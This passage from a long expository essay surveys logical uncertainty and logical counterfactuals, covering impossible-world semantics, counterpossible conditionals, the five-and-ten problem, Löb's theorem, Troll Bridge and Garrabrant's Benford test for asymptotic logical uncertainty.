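The obvious repair makes a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of PA certain of every theorem. It requires each world to contain whatever follows from its contents by one easy step, such as modus ponens. A world that contains the axioms must then contain what follows from them in one step, what follows from those sentences in another, and so on to the end of every proof. If the world also contains a false claim about a digit of pi, it contains the claim's negation too, and by explosion it contains every sentence. Each false claim about a digit then has the same probability as "1 +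 1 = 3".

Using a weaker logic does not avoid the problem. If worlds obey a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, the reasoner still knows every paraconsistent consequence of what they know. Solaki finds this no more realistic than knowing every classical consequence. Elliott makes the same complaint about intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" in general. Arithmetic based on intuitionistic logic still proves what each digit of pi is.

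In 2013 the philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring showed that a more modest repair also fails. This repair doesn't require worlds to contain the results of easy steps. It only discards worlds with an obvious contradiction, meaning one that a single step exposes. Suppose also that worlds are complete, so that each contains A or "not A" for every sentence A. Take a chain of 1,000 conditionals, from "if B0 then B1" and "if B1 then B2" up to "if B999 then B1000". A world that contains B0, all the conditionals and "not B1000" is impossible, but its contradiction might not seem obvious, since it takes 1,000 steps to derive.

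Following the chain always reveals an obvious contradiction. If the world contains every claim up to B1000, it contains both B1000 and "not B1000". Otherwise there is a first claim that it lacks, say B400. The world then contains B399 and "if B399 then B400", but by completeness it also contains "not B400". The same argument works for other proofs, so discarding the obviously impossible worlds leaves only the possible ones.

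Mark Jago avoids this result by giving up completeness. Each of his worlds has one list of sentences that hold and another of sentences that fail, and a sentence can be on neither list. He ranks a world by the size of the smallest proof that the two lists conflict. If a world's lists contain only B0 and the conditionals, which hold, and B1000, which fails, its rank is 1,000. Suppose we discard all worlds of rank 100 or less. Any remaining world where B0 and the conditionals hold and B1000 fails must have at least 100 consecutive claims on neither list, just before the first claim that fails. Otherwise a proof of size 100 or less would show that the lists conflict.

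Jago holds that no precise rank separates obvious impossibilities from subtle ones, so it can be indeterminate whether someone knows a particular consequence of what they know. He uses this to explain why we never seem to find a competent person missing an obvious step, although they must miss one somewhere in a long chain of reasoning.

His account works better for all-or-nothing belief than for probabilities. A reasoner who is certain of A and "if A then B" gives no weight to worlds where B is false, because those have a very low rank. But the reasoner may give weight to worlds where B is on neither list, so P(B) can still be less than 1 and the reasoner might not conclude B. A program also needs a definite cut-off, and choosing 100 rather than 101 is as arbitrary as choosing Kosoy's depth D.

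Solaki prefers to model the steps of reasoning. In her systems, the reasoner uses up resources each time they apply a rule, and knows the conclusion only after that step. This separates what a person knows now from what they could work out with more effort, so someone can be competent without being omniscient. The modeller must still specify which steps the person takes and how much of the person's resources each step uses.

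Elliott raises another difficulty, specific to probability. In the table about the googolth digit, the worlds that lack A have a total weight of 0.4, but P(not A) is 0.5, so "not A" does not pick out the worlds that lack A. If every set of sentences is a world, no other sentence picks them out either, because for any sentence B there is a world that contains both A and B. Standard probability theory still assigns a probability to that set of worlds. The model therefore gives the reasoner at least as many degrees of belief in things no sentence expresses as in things some sentence does. Elliott argues that the restrictions needed to prevent this would make the reasoner largely logical again.

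A defender can say that only the probabilities of sentences represent beliefs and that the other numbers are bookkeeping. That seems reasonable, but it makes the worlds less useful. Elliott objects that a plain list of the believed sentences would represent all-or-nothing belief just as well. By the same reasoning, a list of sentences with their probabilities could replace the worlds here.

### Whether every counterpossible is true

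Impossible worlds help with reasoning from a false mathematical assumption. Bloom and Demski's bettor went wrong because a false claim about a digit implies everything, including a billion-dollar win. In an impossible world, the claim can be true without the bettor winning the billion dollars.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning can be correct or incorrect. On the standard account, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, among the worlds where A is true, B is true in those most like ours. If A is impossible and all worlds are possible, A is true in no world, so the conditional has no counterexample and counts as true. Vacuism is the view that every counterpossible is true for this reason.

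Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, use two claims about Thomas Hobbes to show what is odd about vacuism. Hobbes, a seventeenth-century philosopher, tried to use a ruler and compass to construct a square equal in area to a given circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. The first claim is that if he had succeeded, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. The second is that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised. The first sounds false and the second sounds true, but vacuism makes both true.

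Timothy Williamson defends vacuism partly because it keeps the logic of conditionals strong and simple. He attributes the contrary intuition to people's habit of rejecting "if A, then not B" when they accept "if A, then B". The habit works well when A is possible but misleads them when A is impossible.

Proofs by contradiction give vacuists some support. If there were a largest prime, p, then p! + 1, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p, would be composite, because it is larger than p. It would also be prime, because dividing it by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. The proof needs both conclusions, and the vacuist accepts both. But Huang and Wen think vacuism fits such proofs badly, since it cannot distinguish a substantial hypothesis from an absurd one. Both sides have a point. The proof doesn't require any counterpossible to be false, but a mathematician reaches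 each conclusion by a specific argument, and no such argument leads from Hobbes squaring the circle to the children's recovery.

Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997) keeps the idea of looking at the most similar worlds but includes impossible ones. The claim about the children is false if they are still sick in the most similar worlds where Hobbes succeeds. Nolan considers the condition that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one. Under this condition, if A is possible, the most similar worlds where A is true are all possible too, so ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic.

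An impossible world that differs from ours only in one remote digit of pi seems more similar to ours than a possible world with no stars or people. This is a reason to doubt the condition that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. A reasoner who hasn't computed the digit also can't use this ranking, because they can't tell which worlds are impossible.

### Fermat's Last Theorem again

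A number theorist would say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Vacuism makes this conditional true, but it also makes it true that if the theorem were false, all elliptic curves would be modular.

The number theorist's answer comes from two results. Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve that is not modular. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, later proved that all curves of the relevant type are modular. Together these results rule out a counterexample, but we can still imagine one in several ways. We could keep Ribet's result and drop Wiles's, as the number theorist does. We could also keep Wiles's and suppose Ribet made a mistake, or keep both and suppose multiplication goes wrong for some enormous numbers. Each of these worlds contains some false mathematics, since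 anyone could in principle check by multiplication that a supposed counterexample fails.

In 1990, before Wiles's proof, a mathematician could have used conditional probability to compare the ways Fermat's Last Theorem might be false. Suppose she gave the theorem a 0.1 chance of being false, with 0.095 of that on worlds where some curve is not modular and 0.005 on worlds where Ribet's proof contains a mistake. The probability that some curve is not modular, given that the theorem is false, is then 0.095/0.1, or 0.95. Someone who is now certain of the theorem gives all these worlds probability 0, so they can no longer condition on them. They have to compare the worlds by similarity instead, but Nolan's condition only places them all further away than the possible worlds, without ranking them against each other.

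### Three layers of assumptions

Huang and Wen accept that some counterpossibles are false, but they object to treating all impossibilities alike. Many philosophers hold that gold could not have had a different atomic number, because having 79 protons is what makes an atom gold. Yet "gold has atomic number 50" breaks no law of logic, and we can reason from it normally. They say that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal. Element 50 is tin, which is also a metal. Their logic therefore selects worlds differently for three kinds of assumption.

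| Assumption | Worlds from which the logic selects | What still holds there |
|---|---|---|
| I missed the bus | Metaphysically possible worlds | Classical logic, and facts such as that water is H2O |
| Gold has atomic number 50 | All worlds that obey classical logic | Classical logic |
| Hobbes squared the circle | Worlds that need not obey classical logic | Only the assumption itself |

A conditional is true if its "then" clause is true in all the selected worlds. In the basic version of the logic, there may be no selected worlds for an impossible assumption, which makes the conditional vacuously true. The extended version requires at least one selected world for every assumption. Huang and Wen prove that each version has a complete set of axioms, and that a program can decide which formulas are valid.

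The extended version does not settle whether claims about contradictions are true. In worlds that need not obey logic, sentences have arbitrary truth values. The claim about the sick children is true in a model if they recover in every selected world, and false otherwise. Huang and Wen say that its truth depends on whether the model contains a real connection between the two clauses, but the logic does not determine when such a connection exists. They leave the finer structure of these worlds to future work.

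This limits what we can express about mathematics in the logic. Its formal language has no numbers, so "Hobbes squared the circle" would be a single unanalysed sentence that the person building the model has to declare impossible. If we treat the negation of Fermat's theorem the same way, it belongs in the bottom row with "1 + 1 = 3", and nothing in the logic favours the number theorist's answer.

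### Where the weights come from

The semantics defines impossible possibilities but leaves open Soares and Fallenstein's question about the prior. Equal weights don't work. If we take ten sentences and give the same weight to each of their 1,024 subsets, every sentence belongs to half of the subsets. "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 = 3" then both get probability 1/2, and learning that either is true doesn't change the probability of any other sentence.

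Restricting the set of worlds first helps. Equal weights on ten worlds, one for each possible value of a digit of pi, give Good's probability of 1/10 for each value. But choosing those worlds requires already knowing that the digit has exactly one value, and the semantics also allows unequal weights, as Hacking's axioms did.

The finite approach offers one way to assign probabilities to logically impossible worlds. Kosoy's coin tosses give weights to truth assignments, many of them impossible, and her depth limit serves the same purpose as Halpern and Pucella's test. The resulting probabilities depend on which sentences are listed and where the search stops.

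The economist Barton Lipman instead infers the impossible worlds from a person's preferences. If someone values a prize more under one description than under a logically equivalent one, the model includes worlds where the two descriptions are not equivalent. This method represents the choices a person already makes, but it does not help them decide which weights to adopt.

The choice matters because the weights determine what a reasoner learns from evidence. In the example based on Elliott's method, Goldbach's conjecture had probability 0.8 and one of its instances had 0.5. Two worlds with nonzero weight contain the instance, and both also contain the conjecture, so verifying that single case would make the reasoner certain of the conjecture. The semantics has no rule against this. The lack of a rule is just as serious for a program that chooses an action by working out what would follow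 from each of its possible outputs, since all but one of those outputs are logically impossible.

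## Counterfactuals about what one's own algorithm outputs

A program that decides by comparing actions has to work out what would follow from each. If the program is deterministic, its code and input fix a single output, so supposing that it returns anything else contradicts the code. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that "take the action with the best expected result" is therefore an incomplete instruction until someone specifies what would happen if the program returned an output that it does not return.

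They show why the answer matters with two identical programs that play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, considers only what an action physically causes, so it holds the other program's choice fixed. If the other program cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff in dollars is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting. The theory therefore recommends defecting, and each program gets $1.

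That calculation gives weight to cases where identical programs do different things, which is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein would instead suppose that the algorithm itself returns "cooperate", so that both players cooperate and get $2. Many decision theorists still defend defection, because neither player's choice affects the other's. But anyone who prefers the $2 needs a way to reason about what would happen if an algorithm returned an output it does not actually return.

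### Looking for proofs about oneself

One proposal uses formal logic for this reasoning. The agent is a program, A, and the world is another program, U, which computes the agent's payoff. The agent searches for proofs in PA of sentences of the form "if A returns a, then U returns u", and takes the action with the best proved payoff. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because a proof about U must already account for them.

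*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this fails in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and receives whichever it takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields x dollars and taking the $10 yields y dollars, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent with enough time to search always takes the $5, even though one would expect no such proof to exist.

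The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA proves the sentence "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P. This is surprising because the quoted sentence looks like a harmless statement of confidence in PA, which one might expect PA to prove for every P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that PA, or PA with one extra axiom, cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", and add "not P" to the axioms. The larger theory proves that PA does not prove P. This is equivalent to the larger theory being consistent, since PA would prove P if adding "not P" led to a contradiction. The larger theory therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA proves P.

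In the choice between the two bills, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a false "if" clause implies anything.
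5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4, so PA proves "if PA proves P, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is correct, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent finds the proof by searching longer.

They admit that the example depends on the agent taking the $10 by default. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about the payoffs, starting with the shortest, and takes the action which that proof shows to be better. It takes the $10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short. But if the world's code is long and hard to analyse, the spurious proof may be shorter than the genuine one, because the spurious proof hardly depends on how the world works.

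This problem can arise even when an agent is not reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program does not return "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returned "Medium", the payoff would be 3. Someone using such proofs to find the program's best option could conclude that "Medium" is best.

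### Acting against one's own predictions

A common remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that finds a proof that it will not take some action immediately takes that action. PA can prove from the world's code that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10. Together with P, this would prove that the agent does not take the $10, because it cannot get both $10 and nothing. An agent that applies the chicken rule first would then take the $10 and make P false. Step 2 of the argument fails, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

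If PA is consistent, the agent never has to use the rule. If it found a proof that it will not take the $10, it would take the $10. PA could then also prove that it takes the $10, so PA would be inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot prove what it will do, however easy the choice is. It must also allow for the case where PA is inconsistent and the rule applies, because PA cannot exclude that case.

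Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that avoids spurious proofs without the chicken rule. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best payoff, and the agent would then take an action that PA had ruled out. This version needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists, so no real program can implement it. It is also of little use when payoffs are uncertain, because it can choose between actions only if PA proves their exact payoffs.

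### Preferring the shorter proof

In the five-and-ten problem, the false claim that the agent takes the $10 implies both that it gets $10 and that it gets nothing. Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. Informally, B would be a genuine counterfactual consequence of A if "if A, then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A, then not B". A proof by explosion must first refute A. If the refutation is long, a short proof from A to B probably uses a real connection between them. The number theorist's answer about Fermat's Last Theorem fits this criterion well, because it relies on Ribet's proof, which is presumably shorter than Wiles's.

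*An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* gives another reason to expect such a link. If a process draws sentences at random and favours true ones, it will probably accept the few simple axioms needed for a short proof from A to B before it draws B. Once it has, B follows from A. However, a short proof from A to B is no reason to expect A given B.

Sam Eisenstat found a case where the conjecture gives the wrong answer. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

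Suppose the agent takes action 1. It must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10, and PA can verify that it found one and acted on it. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10. Since the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The payoff is then 0. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0. Unless PA is inconsistent, it does not also prove that action 1 pays 10.

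The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. By the conjecture's standard, if it had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. But PA is presumably consistent whatever the agent does, so the natural answer is that action 1 would have yielded 10. The proof starts from the action and works back to the proof search that must have caused it. This is a legitimate way to explain an action we have seen, but a strange way to find out what an action would bring about.

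Limiting the agent's search to proofs of up to n symbols does not help. PA then eventually proves both that action 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10. The length of the first proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, while any proof of the second must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by comparing the lengths of proofs from assumptions that contradict each other. In effect, a claim's score is the length of the shortest proof of its negation divided by the combined length of the shortest proofs of the claim and its negation. If the claim takes 20 lines to prove and its negation takes 180, the claim scores 180/200, or 0.9. In Eisenstat's example, the assumptions are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. The payoff of 10 then follows in a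 few lines, while a payoff of 0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem, so 10 gets the higher score.

The proposal's author later added that this version fails too, because of another counterexample from Eisenstat. It also helps little when the assumptions obviously contradict each other, because every claim and its negation then have short proofs. Yet mathematicians reasoned sensibly with naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found a short contradiction in it. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, which gives definite answers about impossible worlds, though Eisenstat's example shows that such answers can be wrong.

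### Conditioning on one's own action

Evidential decision theory values each action by the payoff the agent expects given that it takes that action. This handles uncertain payoffs and the game between identical programs, because an agent that cooperates is certain that its copy does too. The calculation fails when the agent knows what it will do. Once it has proved that it will take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, so it can't condition on taking the $10, just as it can't condition on the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

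A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code is always in this position. A limited reasoner reaches it only after refuting the condition, but small probabilities can cause trouble before then. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning, and many other things would probably go wrong. The agent therefore goes left, even if the right path is better. The conditional probability is well defined and may be accurate, but it describes what happens when damage makes the agent go right rather than what would happen if the agent chose to.

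Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues designed so that probabilities behave like market prices, have a related weakness. A conditional probability is in effect the price of a bet that the market cancels if the condition is false. Suppose a trader with most of the money bets that the agent would get nothing by taking the $10. The agent goes by the market price and takes the $5, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. With some logical inductors, the agent would therefore take the $5 forever. Others may do better, but the definition of a logical inductor does not guarantee it.

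Occasional random exploration fixes this failure. If the agent sometimes takes each bill at random, the bet on the $10 sometimes goes ahead and the trader loses money. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But an agent that tries every action will eventually try a disastrous one.

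Even when exploration is safe, what the agent learns from it may not apply to deliberate choices. Suppose the agent gets an extra $100 whenever a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor cannot foresee the random rounds, so in those rounds its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes, and the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10 and almost always misses the $100. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard. A single theft that nobody could foresee might benefit the guard, but an interviewer who can judge character would not hire a person who steals as a matter of policy.

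### Changing the output and everything that depends on it

The interviewer's prediction depends on what kind of person the applicant is, so anyone who imagines the applicant as a thief should also imagine a different prediction. An agent following functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, reasons this way. It treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow, everywhere in the world, if that output were different.

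The model for these counterfactuals is Judea Pearl's method for physical causes, which uses a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To see what would happen if an action were different, one removes the arrows into it, sets its value, and works out the changes that follow. A graph for functional decision theory would also need a node for the algorithm's output, with arrows to every choice and prediction that depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein explain that nobody knows how to draw this graph in general, or how a change should spread through it.

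Recognising exact copies is hard, since another program may run the same algorithm in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Partial copies are harder. Suppose the other player does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. But this calculation requires the other player to have already been described as "the agent's choice, with a 20% chance of reversal", and a real opponent may just have a rough idea of how the agent thinks.

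Mathematics also doesn't determine how to draw the arrows in a dependency graph. A physical cause comes before its effect, but two mathematical facts can each imply the other without either coming first. Suppose a program cooperates if the millionth digit of pi is even, and it defects. To imagine it cooperating, we could suppose that the digit is even, in which case every other program that uses the digit might behave differently too. We could also keep the digit odd and suppose that the program doesn't follow its own code. Both suppositions are impossible, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over the other.

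Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets that many dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting it to settle for 1. If the agent can fully simulate the person and treats the 9 as fixed, it does write 1. But the person chose 9 because of a belief about how such agents decide, so one could argue that the 9 should change when the agent imagines deciding differently, and there is no agreed rule for settling whether it should.

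### Troll Bridge

A rule of this kind would also have to give a sensible answer in Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which turns Eisenstat's counterexample into a story and extends it to agents that use probabilities. An agent can stay put, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if it gets across safely. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the payoff will be −10.

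The agent assigns probability 1 to every theorem. It follows a probabilistic chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing and stays if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected payoff, and stays if the two payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

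1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of Q, so crossing cannot have had the higher expected payoff.
3. The agent must therefore have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

The agent therefore stays because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. If it gave the explosion only a 1% chance, crossing would have an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The argument still works if the explosion loses the agent only a millionth of a point. It also doesn't require omniscience, since a limited agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one.

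Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts a random crossing as a bad reason. Demski reports that an exploring agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. He doesn't give the details of this case. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, does better in one respect, because it keeps crossing if it initially expects crossing to go well.

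A commenter suggested that the reasoning is sane. In the version where the agent acts only on proofs, crossing would mean that it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski compares the agent to a chess player considering an unusual move, who should work out what it leads to on the board without assuming that anyone who makes it must have gone mad and will play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise the player's reasoning might be circular, with the move avoided only because it looks mad and looking mad only because it is avoided. The commenter's reasoning suits an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge, but it is less suitable for the agent, which is still deciding whether to cross.

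Troll Bridge shows that conditioning can go wrong even when every action has positive probability, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about its sanity. The agent needs the chicken rule, or something like it, to prevent spurious proofs that can make it take the $5, but the rule also gives it a way of crossing for a bad reason, which the troll can punish.

### Whether logical uncertainty should supply the answer

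Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote that a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning seems to require a theory of logical uncertainty. There is a good case for this, because an agent that has not finished deciding does not know its own output, just as it does not know an uncomputed digit of pi. It also needs to know how its output bears on the outputs of other programs, such as an opponent that makes the same choice 98% of the time. This is a question about the joint probabilities of logical sentences, and the agent will rarely find a proof that settles it. Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, first released as a technical report the same year. They thought it plausible that a better theory of logical uncertainty would shed some light on logical counterfactuals,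 but they were not sure that a satisfactory account of them exists.

The five-and-ten problem is the best reason to treat counterfactuals separately. The program describing the world is trivial, and the difficulty comes from what the agent can prove about itself. Demski and Garrabrant observe that logical omniscience makes the problem unavoidable for an agent that knows its own code, but giving up omniscience doesn't remove it. Logical inductors support this view, since they handle uncertainty about mathematics well, yet an agent using them can still take the $5.

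The right answer to the five-and-ten problem seems obvious from the outside, because we can replace the agent with one that takes the $10 and see what it gets. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this divides the world in advance into an agent and a gap where the agent goes. An agent inside the world has no such division to start from. People seem to manage anyway. Someone certain to take the $10 may think they would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd belief does no harm, because it still makes the $5 look worse.

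Others would use ordinary conditioning instead of a special theory of counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, so the two should be equal.

Soares and Fallenstein had given an example that seems to count against conditioning. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the agent receives the request, paying proves that there is no scandal, so an agent that conditions on its action pays. On average, such an agent loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An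 agent that always refuses loses only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

The example is less damaging if the agent chooses a policy before any request arrives. It can then condition on each policy, compare the two averages, and decide to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein recommend choosing policies this way, but Demski says none of the proposals in his post deals with problems that require such a choice.

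Troll Bridge remains a difficulty for conditioning, and Demski thinks the solution is to keep counterfactual expectations equal to conditional ones without calculating them from conditional probabilities. Eisenstat had earlier proposed letting agents hold almost any counterfactual beliefs, just as probability theory allows almost any prior probabilities. One of the few requirements was that if A is true, and B would be true if A were, then B is true. According to Demski, Eisenstat later accepted the betting argument for tighter limits on these beliefs.

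Suppose an agent assigns a counterfactual value of 10 to crossing the bridge and 0 to staying, and always takes the action with the higher value. If PA proved that crossing leads to −10, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall, but its counterfactual value could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because 10 exceeds 0, and the bridge would hold. PA therefore cannot show that a proof of Q would imply Q, and Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation can also be 10, so the bookmaker has no difference between the two values to exploit.

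In this example, Demski stipulates that the two values agree. He wanted a set of constraints under which an agent would learn matching values from experience, without having to match them in every hypothetical case. But he had not yet constructed one.

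## Dropping omniscience and judging performance in the long run

An agent that can't yet prove what follows from its actions still has to assign probabilities to the possible consequences. Garrabrant's alternative to the three approaches doesn't require those probabilities to obey exact logical rules at any stage. Instead, a program runs forever, answering an endless series of increasingly hard questions, and the theorems describe its answers to the whole series.

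MIRI gives the example of an agent choosing between two sorting programs, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular dataset. Quicksort is usually faster, but not on every dataset. Running both to compare them would defeat the purpose of choosing, so the agent has to estimate which will be faster before running them.

### Why a single sentence is no test

Given unlimited time, a very crude program will do well on a question about one digit of pi. It starts by giving every sentence probability 0, searches through all proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that in the limit this program gives probability 1 to all the provable sentences and to no others. Its final answer about the digit is right, but its earlier answers are worthless.

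A single early answer is a poor test of a program, because a lucky guess can score better than a carefully chosen probability of 1/10. Luck matters less over a long series of similar questions. If a program gives probability 0.9 to each of a million unrelated claims and only 300,000 of them are true, it has a fault that someone could find and correct.

The test therefore needs a time limit as well as a series of questions. The program must answer each question within a time that depends on the question's place in the list, and the questions must get harder faster than the time grows. Demski's computable approximation, by contrast, may revise its answer about each sentence forever and has to be right only in the limit.

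### The Benford test

In a 2015 report on asymptotic logical uncertainty, Garrabrant and colleagues propose a minimum standard of this kind. The standard uses numbers written with arrows. One arrow raises a number to a power, so 3 ↑ 3 is 3^3, or 27. Each additional arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3 ↑↑ 3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3 ↑↑↑ 3 is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, each the exponent of the one below, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

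The nth sentence in the test is "the first digit of 3 ↑^n 3 is a 1", where ↑^n stands for n arrows. A finite calculation would settle whether each sentence is true. To pass, a program must give the sentences probabilities that tend to log10(2), or about 0.301, as n grows.

The target comes from Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first in many naturally occurring collections of numbers with frequency log10(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow this law. The number 3^k starts with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log10(3) is less than log10(2), and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k runs through the whole numbers. The test uses only a very sparse selection of the powers of 3, so the theorem doesn't show that those powers follow the law.

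For the Nth sentence in a list of all sentences, the program may run for roughly T(N) × N^4 × log T(N) steps, where T can be any increasing function between N and 3 ↑^k N for some fixed k. Direct calculation eventually exceeds even this generous limit, because k is fixed while the number of arrows in the test keeps growing.

### What "looks random" has to mean

A program could pass the test by having 0.301 written into its code. The report therefore also sets a generalised test, which requires the right limit on every sequence that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. "Looks like" has to be defined here, because the truth values are fixed and only look random to someone who can't compute them.

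The definition considers every program that might pick out some of the sentences in advance, within the time limit. If such a program could select a group in which the digit 1 came first half the time, then 0.301 would be a poor estimate for that group. Let k be the length of the selecting program in bits, and let r be the proportion of provable sentences among the first m that it selects. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every selecting program and every m from 3 upwards,

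|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m.

The permitted gap is about 0.015 × c × k after 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 × c × k after a million. Longer programs are allowed a larger gap because there are so many of them that some will select an unusual group of sentences by chance. The gap shrinks at a rate taken from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the running average of independent coin tosses strays from its expected value. If real coin tosses decided which sentences were provable, the sequence would meet the definition with probability 1.

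The algorithm gives the right limit on every irreducible pattern. It therefore passes the Benford test if the first digits in that test form such a pattern, but nobody has proved that they do.

### How the algorithm passes

To assign a probability to sentence N, the algorithm considers the candidates 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It scores each candidate P using pairs of short programs, X and Y, which each pick out a class of sentences that includes the one in question. It goes through the sentences that belong to both classes, stopping at the first one that a proof search fails to settle in the time allowed. Let Q be the number settled and F the proportion of those that are provable. The score of P for this pair is the larger of

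- the length of X in bits;
- |F − P| × √Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)).

X is the proposed reference class, and Y is an attempt to find a part of X where P fits badly. For each Y, the algorithm uses the X that gives the lowest score. It then takes the highest of these scores over all Y, and returns the candidate P for which that highest score is lowest.

Suppose that 301 of the first 1,000 settled sentences are true. For the candidate probability 0.5, the second quantity is then about 4.5 divided by the length of Y. If the proportion is still 0.301 after 100,000 sentences, the quantity rises to about 40 divided by the same length. The penalty for a wrong probability keeps growing as more sentences are settled.

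The proof uses the program Z that recognises the sentences in the sequence. If P is close to the correct value p, taking Z as the reference class keeps the score below some constant C whatever Y is, because the sequence has no exceptional part that a short program could find. If P differs from p by at least a fixed amount, we can take Z as the challenger. A reference class whose program has C bits or more scores at least C, and only finitely many programs are shorter. Each shorter one that remains a candidate eventually has enough settled cases to push its score above C as well. For large N, the winning P must therefore be close to p.

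This resolves the problem of the solved calculations, where a program given 90 outputs, 81 of them equal to 1, still assigned probability 1/2 to the next one being 1. The algorithm doesn't need to be told which sentences belong together, since it tries every class that a short enough program can recognise. But it examines far too many pairs of programs to be practical, and the proof doesn't bound how long its answers take to become good.

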